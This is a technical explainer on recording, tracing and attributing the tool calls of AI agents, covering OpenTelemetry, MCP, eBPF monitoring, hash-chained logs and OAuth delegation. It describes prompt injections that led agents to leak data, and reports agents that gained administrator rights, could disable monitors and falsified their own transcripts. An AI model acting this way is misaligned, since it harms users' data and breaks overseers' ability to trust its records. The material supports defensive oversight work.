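Vendors often justify faster detection by citing how quickly attacks move. The most quoted measure is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine or account to another machine or to greater privileges. CrowdStrike, which sells detection and response, put the average at 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) quotes these figures from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* and adds that data theft has begun within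 four minutes.

The 20-minute response in the worked case would be nine minutes faster than the average intruder but much slower than the fastest. Microsoft 365's audit search has a delay of an hour or more, so a company that relied on it would be slower than even the average intruder.

These figures mainly concern human attackers, who have to find a password or a weakness before they can reach the customer database. A company's own agent has access to it from the start, so the defender's time to respond starts when the agent reads the first record. Breakout time is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent could disclose data by mistake or under someone else's influence.

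Attacks by agents can also be slow. OpenAI's agents took about two days to get from the application they had taken over on Modal to their first data from Hugging Face. On the busiest day, the recovered actions averaged only about five a minute across hundreds of agents. A SIEM with ordinary delays had time to catch them, although this is one incident with an incomplete record, and the agents had to discover their route as they went.

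### The objection that "machine speed" is marketing

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017 and writes as MalwareTech, disputes the claims that AI is making attackers much faster and that only AI can stop them. Automated attacks are decades old. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that one would need 20 seconds to four and a half minutes just to process his article.

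MalwareTech also points out that average breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI, but Hutchins finds little evidence that AI caused the acceleration. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts his conclusions but accuses him of trusting only the CrowdStrike numbers that help him. The criticism of his selectivity is fair, since an average from one vendor's customers may not describe everyone else. But Hutchins mostly questions whether the 89% rise shows that AI made attacks faster, and he can do that while accepting the breakout times.

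Hutchins's evidence that AI attackers remain weak is less convincing. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a simulated company network with no active defenders in three of ten attempts. Hutchins stresses the seven failures, but the success rate was still rising with the budget for each attempt, and the result covers only one model. He also writes that automated attacks by AI are extremely rare, based on his impression from years of studying criminal groups. The attack on Hugging Face shows that such attacks can happen without a criminal group choosing to use AI.

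The most important objection here is about response time, and it applies whoever is attacking. Hutchins argues that companies buy AI to assess alerts faster, but the slow part is containing an incident once it is confirmed. If containment takes 30 minutes and the average intruder needs 29, the intruder succeeds even if the AI assesses the alert instantly. Companies should instead restrict in advance what an intruder can do, and respond automatically to the few kinds of alert that are almost never false.

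The worked case supports him on this point. Suppose the security team spends half of its ten minutes assessing the alert and the other half revoking the credential. An AI that assessed the alert instantly would reduce the total time from 20 minutes to 15 and the exposure from 60,000 records to 45,000. The rate limit, which involves no AI and could have been set up twenty years ago, reduces the exposure to 2,000 records.

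But most of the specific defences that Hutchins recommends would not help against an agent that has legitimate access to the customer database. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, protects stored passwords from intruders. Another Windows feature gives each computer a different administrator password, and network segmentation prevents unnecessary connections between machines. All three make it harder to move from one machine to another, which the agent does not need to do. His example of an automatic response, which relies on an alert about password theft, also has no close equivalent for an agent whose job is to read customer records.

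His advice to give accounts only the privileges they need does apply to agents. An agent answering a question about one order needs to read only one customer's record. If its credential allowed nothing else, a hidden instruction could make it disclose that record but not the other 59,999, no matter how late the log arrived.

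## How are tool calls and data access captured while the agent runs?

A SIEM and an investigator reading logs a year later can both search only the records they receive, so a company has to create those records while the agent is working. It can capture them inside the agent software, at the boundary between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system underneath.

### Inside the agent software

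The usual method is to run each tool through a wrapper, a short function that records the arguments, runs the tool and records the result. Many agent frameworks also offer hooks, which are points where the framework runs the company's own code, such as just before a tool call. Wrappers and hooks can access nearly everything the agent software holds, including the employee's instruction, the model's messages and any approval.

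Many of them write their records as spans in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a tool call should include the tool's name, an identifier for the call and, if the call fails, the type of error. The call's arguments and results are optional and carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The model's instructions, inputs and outputs should not be recorded by default either. With these defaults, the company's log would again not show which customer the agent looked up.

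The conventions still have "Development" status, so field names may change. TrueFoundry, a vendor, also points out that the spans appear only if the framework or added software emits them. A company can therefore adopt the standard and still have no record of a tool that a developer connected by hand.

Wrappers also miss anything that happens outside the code they surround. If the agent runs a script, the wrapper records the command and what the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the addresses it contacted. The company needs operating system records for those, and records from the database and mail service to confirm that the actions took effect.

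### At the boundary

A gateway records calls in one format whichever framework the agent uses, and it runs outside the software being monitored. Since the July revision of MCP, each request sent over the web has to name the method and the tool in its headers. Servers reject requests whose headers don't match the body, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A gateway can now route and count calls without reading the body, which is faster, but it then can't record arguments or results.

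The revision may also make some approvals easier to capture. A server that needs confirmation, for instance before deleting files, now returns the question as a result, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the mail server asked for approval this way, the question and answer would both pass through the gateway, which could record them with the call. A recorded "yes" would show only that the client sent it, not that a person clicked a button.

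A gateway misses calls that don't go through it, and it can't match a call to its run unless the agent software passes on an identifier.

### In the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs no change to the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which lets small, pre-checked programs run inside the core of the operating system. One of these programs attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, and copies the text exchanged between the agent and its model while it is still readable. Another detects new processes, opened files and network connections.

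AgentSight then has to connect what the model asked for with what the machine did. It records which process started which, so if the agent opens a shell and the shell starts a script, the script still counts as the agent's. It also looks for actions that follow a model's response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and for file names, web addresses and commands that appear in both the response and the action.

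Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a coding agent told to build a program. The program's documentation led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The command looked like a normal part of the build, so a wrapper might have recorded nothing suspicious. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model judged the sequence to be an attack.

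This was a single staged attack, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. It overstates the method's ability to "definitively" establish causes, because two events can fall within half a second of each other by chance, especially when several agents share a machine. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the monitor and three without, and an agent's running time varies anyway, so the result shows little more than that the slowdown is small.

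AgentSight also monitors only activity on the machine it runs on. It could record that the agent connected to the customer database, but not what the database did with the query or whether the employee had permission to see the customer's data. An agent that gains administrator rights over the machine, as OpenAI's agents did in July, could probably turn AgentSight off.

The table compares the three places for four events that might occur in the run behind the customer email.

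| Event | Inside the agent software | Gateway | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up a customer with its normal tool | Arguments, result and the instruction behind it | Arguments and result, if it reads the body | A connection, and the text if the monitor can read the traffic |
| The model writes a draft and discards it | The draft | Nothing | The draft, if the monitor can read the traffic with the model |
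| The employee approves the email in the agent's window | The approval | Nothing, unless the request for approval passes through it | Nothing useful |
| The agent runs a script that copies a file to an outside address | The command and any printed output | Nothing | The process, the file and the connection |

No capture method gives a complete record, and few systems combine methods. A survey by Wang and colleagues compared 16 approaches to logging. Most record individual calls to models and tools well, including their inputs and results. Fewer preserve the links between agents or the permissions behind an action. Most also capture their records from inside the agent software, and the survey cites only two that combine these with records from outside it. These are research systems, so the survey can't show how common the gaps are in companies.

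The right combination depends on what the agent can do. If the agent that writes to customers has only a few tools and can't run commands, wrappers and a gateway would capture all its actions, and an operating-system monitor would add little. A coding agent that can run any command needs the monitor, because most of its effects may occur in processes that wrappers and gateways can't observe.

### Passing an identifier from agent to tool

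To combine these records, the company needs a value that they share. OpenTelemetry uses a trace identifier, a random number that the agent software creates at the start of a run and attaches to every span. The software has to pass this number on to each tool server, and MCP requests have a field for such additional information. Model Context Protocol has fixed the names and formats of three entries in that field, of which the most important is "traceparent". Model Context Protocol gives this example:

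00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

The first two digits are the version of the format. The long string is the trace identifier, and the shorter string identifies the span that made the call. The final 01 means the caller is keeping its own part of the trace.

In the customer email run, the agent software would open a span for the call to the mail server and include the span's identifier and the trace identifier in the request. The mail server would then open its own span with the same trace identifier and name the agent's span as its parent. If it called another service to check the recipient's address, it would pass on the trace identifier and name its own span as the parent. Monitoring software that received all these spans could arrange them in a single tree. The monitoring vendor OpenObserve notes that the method also works for tool servers on the agent's own machine,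 because the identifiers travel inside the message rather than in a web header.

The tree can break in several places. MCP makes passing on trace information optional. According to Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the documentation for part of an agent development kit, the kit adds the identifier to outgoing calls but connects the server's spans only if the server runs in the same process as the agent. Even this requires changes to private parts of version 1 of the official MCP package. Version 2 passes on trace information by itself, so a company using both versions may have complete trees for some tools and broken ones for others.

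A server that belongs to another company may receive and log the identifier, but it will normally send its spans to its owner's monitoring system. The delivery company's records would then be available only on request, although both companies could at least search for the same identifier. Sampling decisions can also pass from one system to the next. If the agent software is not going to keep a run, it ends the traceparent in 00, and servers that follow the caller's decision discard their spans too.

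Lost connections cause another kind of break. Under the July revision, if a response stream breaks, the request is lost and the client must send it again under a new request identifier (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). If the mail server has already sent the email by then, the customer gets two. An investigator who matched records by request identifier would see two unrelated requests, but the trace identifier would still connect them if the client reused it.

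The trace also ends when the message enters the ordinary email system, which doesn't use trace identifiers. The agent software can still link the trace to the mail service's log by recording the message identifier that the mail service assigns and logs.

### A complete record of the email step

The table below is an invented record of the agent sending the customer email, the eighth of the ten actions in the run. It contains several hashes, which are short strings that a public formula computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the data gives a different one. The only way to recover the data from a hash is to guess the data and check whether its hash matches.

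| Field | Value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | Finds the other records of the run |
| Step and parent | Step 8; the model requested it after the approval in step 7 | Gives the order and what led to the call |
| Start and end | 14:02:11.318 to 14:02:11.902 UTC | Separates calls made in the same second |
| Tool and version | send_email, version 2.3, with a hash of its description | Identifies the tool as the model saw it |
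| Identity context | Employee, agent, credential and permission | Ties the action to a person |
| Arguments | Recipient and subject; hash of the text, with a reference to the stored copy | Shows what the agent tried to send |
| Result | Accepted, with the mail service's message identifier | Leads to the mail service's own record |
| Possible sources | Results of steps 1, 2 and 3 | Lists the data that the model had when it wrote |
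| Data labels | Text: customer data. Steps 1 and 2: internal. Step 3: from outside | Shows that customer data left the company |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 12 of the rules; approval from step 7, with a hash of the approved text | Shows which rule applied and what the employee approved |
| Previous record | Hash of the record for step 7 | Helps to reveal later changes |

The policy field solves a problem with the company's original log. If the hash of the approved text matches the hash of the text the agent sent, the employee approved exactly that message. If the hashes differ, the text changed after the approval.

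The list of possible sources is less conclusive. It shows that the model had the results of the first three steps in its context when it wrote the email, but the model may have used only one of them. The list still narrows the search a lot for a short run, but after a few hundred steps it could include most of what the agent had read that day.

OpenTelemetry's list of fields for tool calls covers the identifiers, the tool's name, the arguments and the result. It has no standard fields for the tool's version, possible sources, data labels, approvals or policy decisions. A company can add its own fields to a span, but other companies' monitoring software won't be able to interpret them.

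### Changes to the agent's working context

Even a complete record of tool calls may not show why the agent acted as it did. The model works from its context, the text that the agent software assembles for each request, and the software keeps changing that text during a long run. When the context gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary (compaction). It may also save notes to a memory for later runs, or return the agent to an earlier state after an error (rollback).

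Suppose the employee had told the agent not to mention the customer's payment dispute, but a later compaction left that instruction out of the summary and the agent mentioned the dispute in the email. Someone reading a log of the employee's instruction and the tool calls would likely think the agent had ignored the instruction, when the software had removed it. The company would probably blame the model and replace it, and the new model would have the same problem.

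Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect evidence that such faults can be common. In one test they cite, compaction kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. In another, a web agent saved hidden instructions from a manipulated product page to memory and later recalled them on other websites. Failed rollbacks can be even harder to trace, because servers that run models often keep a cache of text they have already processed. In a third test, leftovers in this cache changed a decision after a rollback in 25 of 63 cases. The deleted text no longer appeared in the request, so an investigator with a full copy of every request would have found nothing wrong. Researchers designed these tests to expose the faults, so the rates in ordinary use may be lower.

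Shah and Kathrotia propose that the agent software write a record whenever it moves information into or out of the context. They list eight such transfers, including tool results, compaction, memory writes, rollbacks and handovers to another agent. Each record contains the hashes and labels of what went in and what came out, so an investigator can follow a piece of text from one transfer to the next. For a compaction, the record also shows which of the user's constraints survived.

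A test of the idea used 240 multi-step runs, half of them normal and half with a deliberate fault. The six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each, included a lost constraint, an approval that the agent used twice, and a rollback that left the cache in place.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs where the right step was identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
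| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks compare identifiers, hashes and permissions without a language model. They missed only runs in which the software had paraphrased a constraint until it lost its meaning. The OpenTelemetry baseline wrongly flagged 42 of the 120 normal runs because it had no record of which privileged actions an employee had approved.

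These results probably overstate what a company would gain, because Shah and Kathrotia wrote the software and chose the faults, which match the fields in their records. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing on live agents. A company could store the additional fields in OpenTelemetry spans, so the comparison is not an argument against OpenTelemetry as a format.

When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields linking inputs to outputs, the share of faulty runs in which they could identify the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval and cache identifiers reduced it to 65.0%, and removing the comparison of constraints before and after compaction reduced it to 83.3%. A company that can add only one field to its logs should therefore consider recording where each input came from.

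### Protecting the record from changes

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry. The table shows three entries from the customer email run, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The employee approves the revised draft | 90be | a3f1 |
| 8 | The agent sends the email | a3f1 | 5c20 |
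| 9 | The agent adds a note to the customer's record | 5c20 | e97b |

The software computes each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. If somebody later edits entry 7 to name a different employee, its hash changes, perhaps to 41d8. Entry 8 still contains the original hash, a3f1, so anyone who checks the chain will notice the mismatch.

The editor could hide the change by computing new hashes for entries 7, 8 and 9, which would take a fraction of a second because the formula is public. Digital signatures prevent this if a separate service signs each entry with a secret key that the editor doesn't have. Without that key, the editor can't produce valid signatures for the new versions, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

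Signatures don't help if the editor deletes entry 9, because entries 7 and 8 still form a valid chain. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. An auditor who holds e97b would notice that the chain now ends at 5c20. Shah and Kathrotia describe an existing system, Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. In tests with synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

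Append-only storage blocks changes and deletions, though an administrator may be able to turn this protection off. Its main benefit is preventing the agent from altering its own log. An agent that can rewrite the log can also recompute the chain, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their transcripts in July. The agent's tools should therefore have no credential for the store. If the agent can run commands on the machine where the wrapper runs, it may also find the wrapper's credential, so it is safer to write the log from a gateway or service on a separate machine.

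A hash chain shows whether somebody changed an entry later, but not whether the entry was true when the software wrote it or whether any actions went unrecorded. If the mail tool returned "accepted" for a message that the mail service then rejected, the chain would preserve the mistake. Labels that record where data came from can also be wrong from the start. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one line planted in a tool's output defeated a simple check of the data's source in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to take the source from the call that returned the data and ignore any claim in the text.

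Shah and Kathrotia say their method does not cover compromised agent software or an operator who can rewrite the store. But in a dispute with a customer or regulator, the operator is the one with a reason to rewrite it. The customer or regulator would have to rely on hashes held elsewhere, or on records from someone with no stake in the result.

### How much storage full records need

Srikumar and Nguyen argued that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical. In *Springdrift*, Brady (2026) gives a rare measurement of how much storage an agent's logs and memory need. Springdrift is software that runs one agent continuously for weeks and logs each model call, tool call, safety decision and handover. Over 23 days, the agent made 3,797 tool calls, and its logs and memory took up 41.3 MB, or about 11 KB per tool call. At that rate, a company whose agents made a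 million tool calls a day would need about 11 GB a day, or about 2 TB for six months, which fits on a single disk.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The 41.3 MB includes emails, plans and the agent's memories, so the tool calls alone took less space. Storing every prompt in full could take more. Springdrift's models processed about 10.8 million tokens, or about 43 MB of text at four characters per token, so a separate copy of all that text would roughly double the total.

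Logs of agents with long conversations take up much more storage. If the software resends 100,000 tokens at every step and the log keeps a full copy each time, each call takes about 400 KB, and a million calls take 400 GB. Most of this is repetition, which the software can avoid by storing each message once and recording which messages each request contained. Images are harder to reduce. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving screenshots for a thousand steps takes hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with about half a megabyte for their text records.

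They consider full-content logging expensive at scale and recommend short records that point to content stored elsewhere. Their records average 524 bytes, and the fixed checks typically add less than a tenth of a millisecond to each step. But they assume a much larger scale of a million runs a day, with a thousand recorded transfers in each. Those billion records would take up about half a terabyte a day in short form and 11 TB at Springdrift's rate. A very large operator might reasonably find 11 TB a day impractical, but most companies will never record nearly that much.

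SIEM vendors often charge by the amount of data they take in, so a company might keep full records in cheaper storage and send only the short records to its SIEM. Reading records can also cost far more than storing them, as the $400,000 analysis of OpenAI's transcripts showed. For ordinary runs, though, good records can be easy to read. Brady used Springdrift's logs to reconstruct a 56-second episode with six model calls and five tool calls, without access to the running system. He was examining his own software, so an outsider might find it harder.

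### Secrets and personal data in the record

Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit what a company records. Besides customer data, a full log might contain passwords or access keys, if a tool takes them as arguments or prints them in its results. Anyone who could read the log could use those credentials, so an attacker might find the log more valuable than the database.

The safest place to remove a secret is in the wrapper or gateway, before the record reaches the store. Software can recognise many access keys by their format and replace them with a marker. It is less reliable at finding personal data in free text, such as a customer's mention of an illness or a neighbour's name. Removing too much damages the evidence, which can happen in the conversation excerpts that Defender collects.

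Replacing personal data with a hash does not always hide it. If customer numbers have six digits, anybody can hash all million possible numbers and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers, which nobody can compute without a secret key. An investigator with the key can still find every record about one customer, while other readers see only meaningless strings.

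OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems handling sensitive data or large volumes store the text itself separately and keep only a reference to it in the span. It also advises that the software offer the text for upload even when sampling discards the span, so the text of the customer email could survive in a system that kept only one trace in ten. Without the span, the company needs another way to find the text, such as a run identifier stored with it. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a common way to record the references.

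Separating the content also helps with deletion. Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, which is a problem if a customer has a legal right to erasure. If the chain contains only a keyed hash of the content, the company can delete the content and leave the chain intact. It could then still show that the agent sent an email at 14:02, but no longer what the email contained. Deletion is harder when the agent has memory. Shah and Kathrotia say that a company must keep the original conversation for as long as the agent remembers anything from it, so that an investigator can trace the memory to its source. If an agent remembers a customer for five years, the company would need to keep five years of that customer's conversations.

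Staff who keep the agent running mostly need times, errors and tool names, so they can work without the content store. Investigators need the content, but usually for one run at a time, and the company can log each time they open it. The agent itself should rarely have access. Springdrift lets its agent read its own logs, and Brady reports that the agent used them to diagnose a fault in how the system recorded its activity. If a customer-service agent had the same access, an attacker could hide an instruction in one email to make it read the records of every customer it had ever helped.

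## How is each action tied to a person, an agent and a permission?

Suppose the company that sent the customer email runs twelve agents, and all of them open the customer database through one service account (an account for programs rather than people) called svc-agents. After the complaint, the database log shows that svc-agents read customer 88213's record at 14:01:03. The query could have come from any of the twelve agents, in any run then in progress, for any employee, or from anyone who had copied the account's key. An entry like this adds nothing to attribution completeness, however carefully the database logs its queries.

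*MCPs identity crisis* (2025), a developer's blog post, defends teams that give each MCP server one fixed key. It argues that this was the simplest solution that worked, because no standard showed teams how to pass an employee's identity on to the services behind the server. Security guidance forbade forwarding the employee's token, and the emerging alternative meant adding a whole authorization system to every server. The post gives no figures on how many teams use a fixed key.

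Other companies let the agent use the employee's own access, through either impersonation or delegation. The table shows invented log entries for the same query under a shared key and under each of these two methods.

| | Shared key | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or user in the log | svc-agents | employee-4417 | employee-4417 |
| Acting program in the log | None | None | lookup-agent, called by support-agent |
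| Permission in the log | None | customers:read | customers:read |
| Who could have made the query | Anyone with the key | The employee, or any program with a token for them | The lookup agent, for the employee |

Under impersonation, the database can't distinguish the agent from the employee. This is enough to control access, because the agent can do only what the employee could. For an investigation, it may be worse than the shared key, because the log shows a named employee opening a record they may never have seen.

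Even the delegation entry doesn't identify the run, so the company still needs the trace identifier in each entry.

### Delegation by token exchange

OAuth is the standard behind most screens that ask a user to let an application into their account. An authorization server checks the user's identity and issues a token, a string that the application presents with each request instead of a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is a published Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard that defines how a program can trade one token for another.

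To get a new token, the program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it is acting for. It can also send an actor token, which represents the program itself, and specify where it wants to use the new token and with which permissions, known as scopes. If it sends only a subject token, as in the standard's impersonation example, the new token identifies only that person. If it also sends an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both the person and the program, so a company that wants its logs to show delegation has to check what its tokens contain.

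The authorization server also has to decide whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can include a "may_act" claim that names the permitted agent. The server should make the agent prove its identity, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for new tokens.

Suppose the support agent passes the customer lookup to a second agent, which queries the database. This takes two exchanges.

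| | Employee's token | After the first exchange | After the second exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid at | Authorization server | Lookup agent | Customer database |
| Subject | employee-4417 | employee-4417 | employee-4417 |
| Actor | None; support-agent may act | support-agent | lookup-agent, previously support-agent |
| Scope | Read customers, read orders, send mail | Read customers, read orders | Read customers |
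| Lifetime | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

Decoded, the token that reaches the database looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "iat": 1789480860,
  "exp": 1789480920,
  "sub": "employee-4417",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The fields "iss" and "aud" name the issuer and the intended recipient. The two long numbers are times in seconds since 1970, and they make the token valid from 14:01:00 to 14:02:00 UTC on 15 September 2026. The outer "act" names the agent presenting the token, and the inner one names the agent before it in the chain. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest agent in the innermost one.

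The chain is not fully reliable. Under the standard, the database must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that copying earlier actors' names into a new token does not mean the issuing server has independently authenticated them. The support agent's name is therefore only as reliable as the servers that passed it along. The chain can also mislead without any dishonesty. If the lookup agent exchanges its token twice, for instance to narrow the scope, an authorization server may list the agent twice, and the log will appear to show a handover that did not happen.

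The standard also doesn't require each token to be narrower than the last. In one of its examples, the new token has exactly the same scopes as the old one. A careless request can even widen access, because a program that asks for two scopes at two services in one request is asking for both scopes at both services. An agent that needs to read from the database and send through the mail service should therefore request separate tokens.

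Short lifetimes matter because a token exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the company revokes the employee's token at 14:01:10, the database token may keep working until 14:02:00. At the 50 records a second assumed earlier for the fast agent, those 50 seconds are enough for 2,500 records. Microsoft's *Agent token claims* includes a sample token for an agent that acts on its own. It is valid for just over eight hours, long enough for about 1.45 million records at the same rate. With one-minute tokens, the agent has to request a new token from the authorization server every minute, and the server can refuse.

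Long tasks give companies a reason to relax this. The server can issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens after the employee has gone home. A database log entry from three in the morning would still name employee-4417 as the subject, but it would not show that the employee had asked for anything that night.

### What exists in late 2026

#### The Model Context Protocol

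Authorization is optional in MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web, while a server on the agent's own machine should take its credentials from that machine's settings. Those credentials could be the employee's or a key that the whole department shares.

A web server must reject any token that the authorization server issued for another service, and it must not pass on the tokens it receives. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* explains that if the server forwards a token to a database, the database's log could show the request under an identity other than the server's. The server also can't always tell its clients apart when they use tokens issued for other services.

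The server therefore needs a separate token to query the database, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security considerations*. The protocol doesn't specify how the server should get one on the employee's behalf. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) points to an open request to add token exchange for this purpose and says every company currently improvises. A company can follow MCP's rules exactly between the agent and the server and still use svc-agents between the server and the database.

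Permissions can also grow during a run. If a call fails because the token lacks a scope, the agent software can request a new token with that scope plus those it requested before. The support agent might start with permission to read orders and finish with permission to read customer records and send mail too. The log therefore has to record permissions with each call, because a single record per run would be wrong for some calls.

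Model Context Protocol's optional *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension lets a company decide centrally which employees can use which MCP servers. It became stable on 18 June 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026), although the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that it builds on an IETF draft. Employees no longer see a consent screen for each server, so an investigator who wants to know who permitted the agent to use the customer database would have to look for an administrator's policy instead of an employee's consent.

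#### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft gives agents directory identities through Entra Agent ID, which has been generally available since April 2026, according to a copy of Microsoft's release note, *General Availability* (2026). An agent can act in three ways, and its tokens differ for each.

| How the agent acts | Type of subject in the token | Subject identifier | Agent identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
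| For an employee | User | The employee | The agent |
| On its own | Application | The agent | The agent |
| Through a user account of its own | User | The agent's user account | The agent |

A database that treated every "user" as a human would misidentify an agent's own account as an employee's. Microsoft includes a code in the token to prevent this, but the database has to read it. Monitoring rules also need updating because, as Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns, agents appear in sign-in logs under new values that existing rules and alerts don't cover.

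When an agent acts for an employee, an application first has to obtain the employee's token and pass it on. Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026) states that the agent's blueprint, the template from which the company creates agents, can't start an interactive sign-in itself. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, Entra checks during the exchange that an intermediate token belongs to the blueprint and corresponds to the agent making the request. An agent therefore can't obtain a token just by giving another agent's name.

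Microsoft puts the agent's name in a field called "azp", which normally identifies the application that requested a token. McGuinness argues against this use of the field because several agents may share one registered application. This objection is weaker for Entra because every agent identity there has its own application number. But the token claims Microsoft documents cover only one agent and its parent application. If the support agent passed the lookup to a second agent, the database would apparently receive the second agent's identity but not the first's.

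Microsoft advises services to log the parent application, as Entra's sign-in logs do. An identity product's sign-in log records that an agent obtained a token, but not which customer records the agent then read, so the database has to copy the identities from the token into its own log. If the database accepts only a username and password, the MCP server in front of it has to keep that record instead.

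#### Workload identity, drafts and NIST

Workload identity replaces a service account's stored key with a short-lived credential that the computing platform issues to a running program after checking what it is. SPIFFE, an established open standard, defines a common format for such identities. If someone copies a credential that expires within the hour, it is of little use to them the next day. The credential identifies the program, so if all twelve agents run inside one program, they still share an identity. It also doesn't identify the employee, but the company could use it as the actor token in a token exchange, with the employee's token as the subject.

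McGuinness's draft tries to make such combinations consistent across companies. It requires each actor's name to come with the naming system it belongs to, since two companies may both have a "support-agent", and recommends a label for the type of actor, such as an AI agent or an ordinary service. Another draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), addresses the weakness of nested names. It points out that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain over several exchanges, and defines six ways to do so. Some disclose only part of the chain to the recipient. This protects details of the company's internal systems but leaves the recipient's log incomplete, so an investigator needs the company's records to fill in the rest.

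In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements.

| Item | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | Published standard |
| SPIFFE workload identity | Published open standard |
| MCP authorization | Optional part of a published protocol |
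| MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable optional extension, built on an IETF draft |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Commercial product; some features in preview |
| McGuinness's actor profile | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| Prasad and colleagues' actor chains | Draft of June 2026, with an expiry date of 17 December |
| NIST on agent identity | Concept paper |

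Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and it hasn't endorsed either of these. A company that wants to record delegation in its logs today can use the published standard within its own systems, where it controls the authorization server. Recording delegation across company boundaries depends on private agreements.

### Permission, execution and cause

Nian and colleagues separate who is permitted to act from who actually caused an outcome. Research on delegation addresses the first question, but they consider the second largely unsolved when several agents are involved. An investigator reading a log entry can also confuse both with who carried out the action. An entry that names employee-4417, support-agent and lookup-agent therefore doesn't necessarily show who was responsible.

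Suppose the delivery company's service returns the order status along with a hidden instruction to include the customer's account notes in any reply. The support agent asks the lookup agent for the notes, the lookup agent reads them from the database, and the support agent puts them in the email.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who was permitted? | The support agent and the lookup agent, with the employee's authority to read customer records | The authorization server's decision; the token's subject and scope |
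| Who executed the query? | The lookup agent | The token's current actor; the database log |
| What caused it? | Text from the delivery company's service | Nothing in the token |

Every token in this run is genuine, and the chain is the same as if the employee had wanted the notes in the email. The authorization server issues tokens to parties that request access, but the delivery company's text reached the model as data, without an access request. It influenced the model's next tool call, which the agent made with its own valid token.

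The same gap exists without an attacker. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent. The second agent picks a third-party skill (a packaged set of instructions or tools), which calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log in their example records only the second agent's call. A delegation token would add the first agent, but probably not the skill, because a skill usually runs inside the agent and uses its identity. If badly written instructions in the skill caused the disclosure, the token chain would identify the agent that loaded them.

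A record of each step's possible sources would at least include the delivery company's text. The investigator could then replay the step many times with and without that text. If the agent requested the notes in most runs with the text and in none without it, the text would be the likely cause.

MCP lets a server work out the required scope from a call's arguments, so the company could limit each token to one customer's record. Such a token would not have prevented the disclosure in this run, because the notes belong to the customer being written to.

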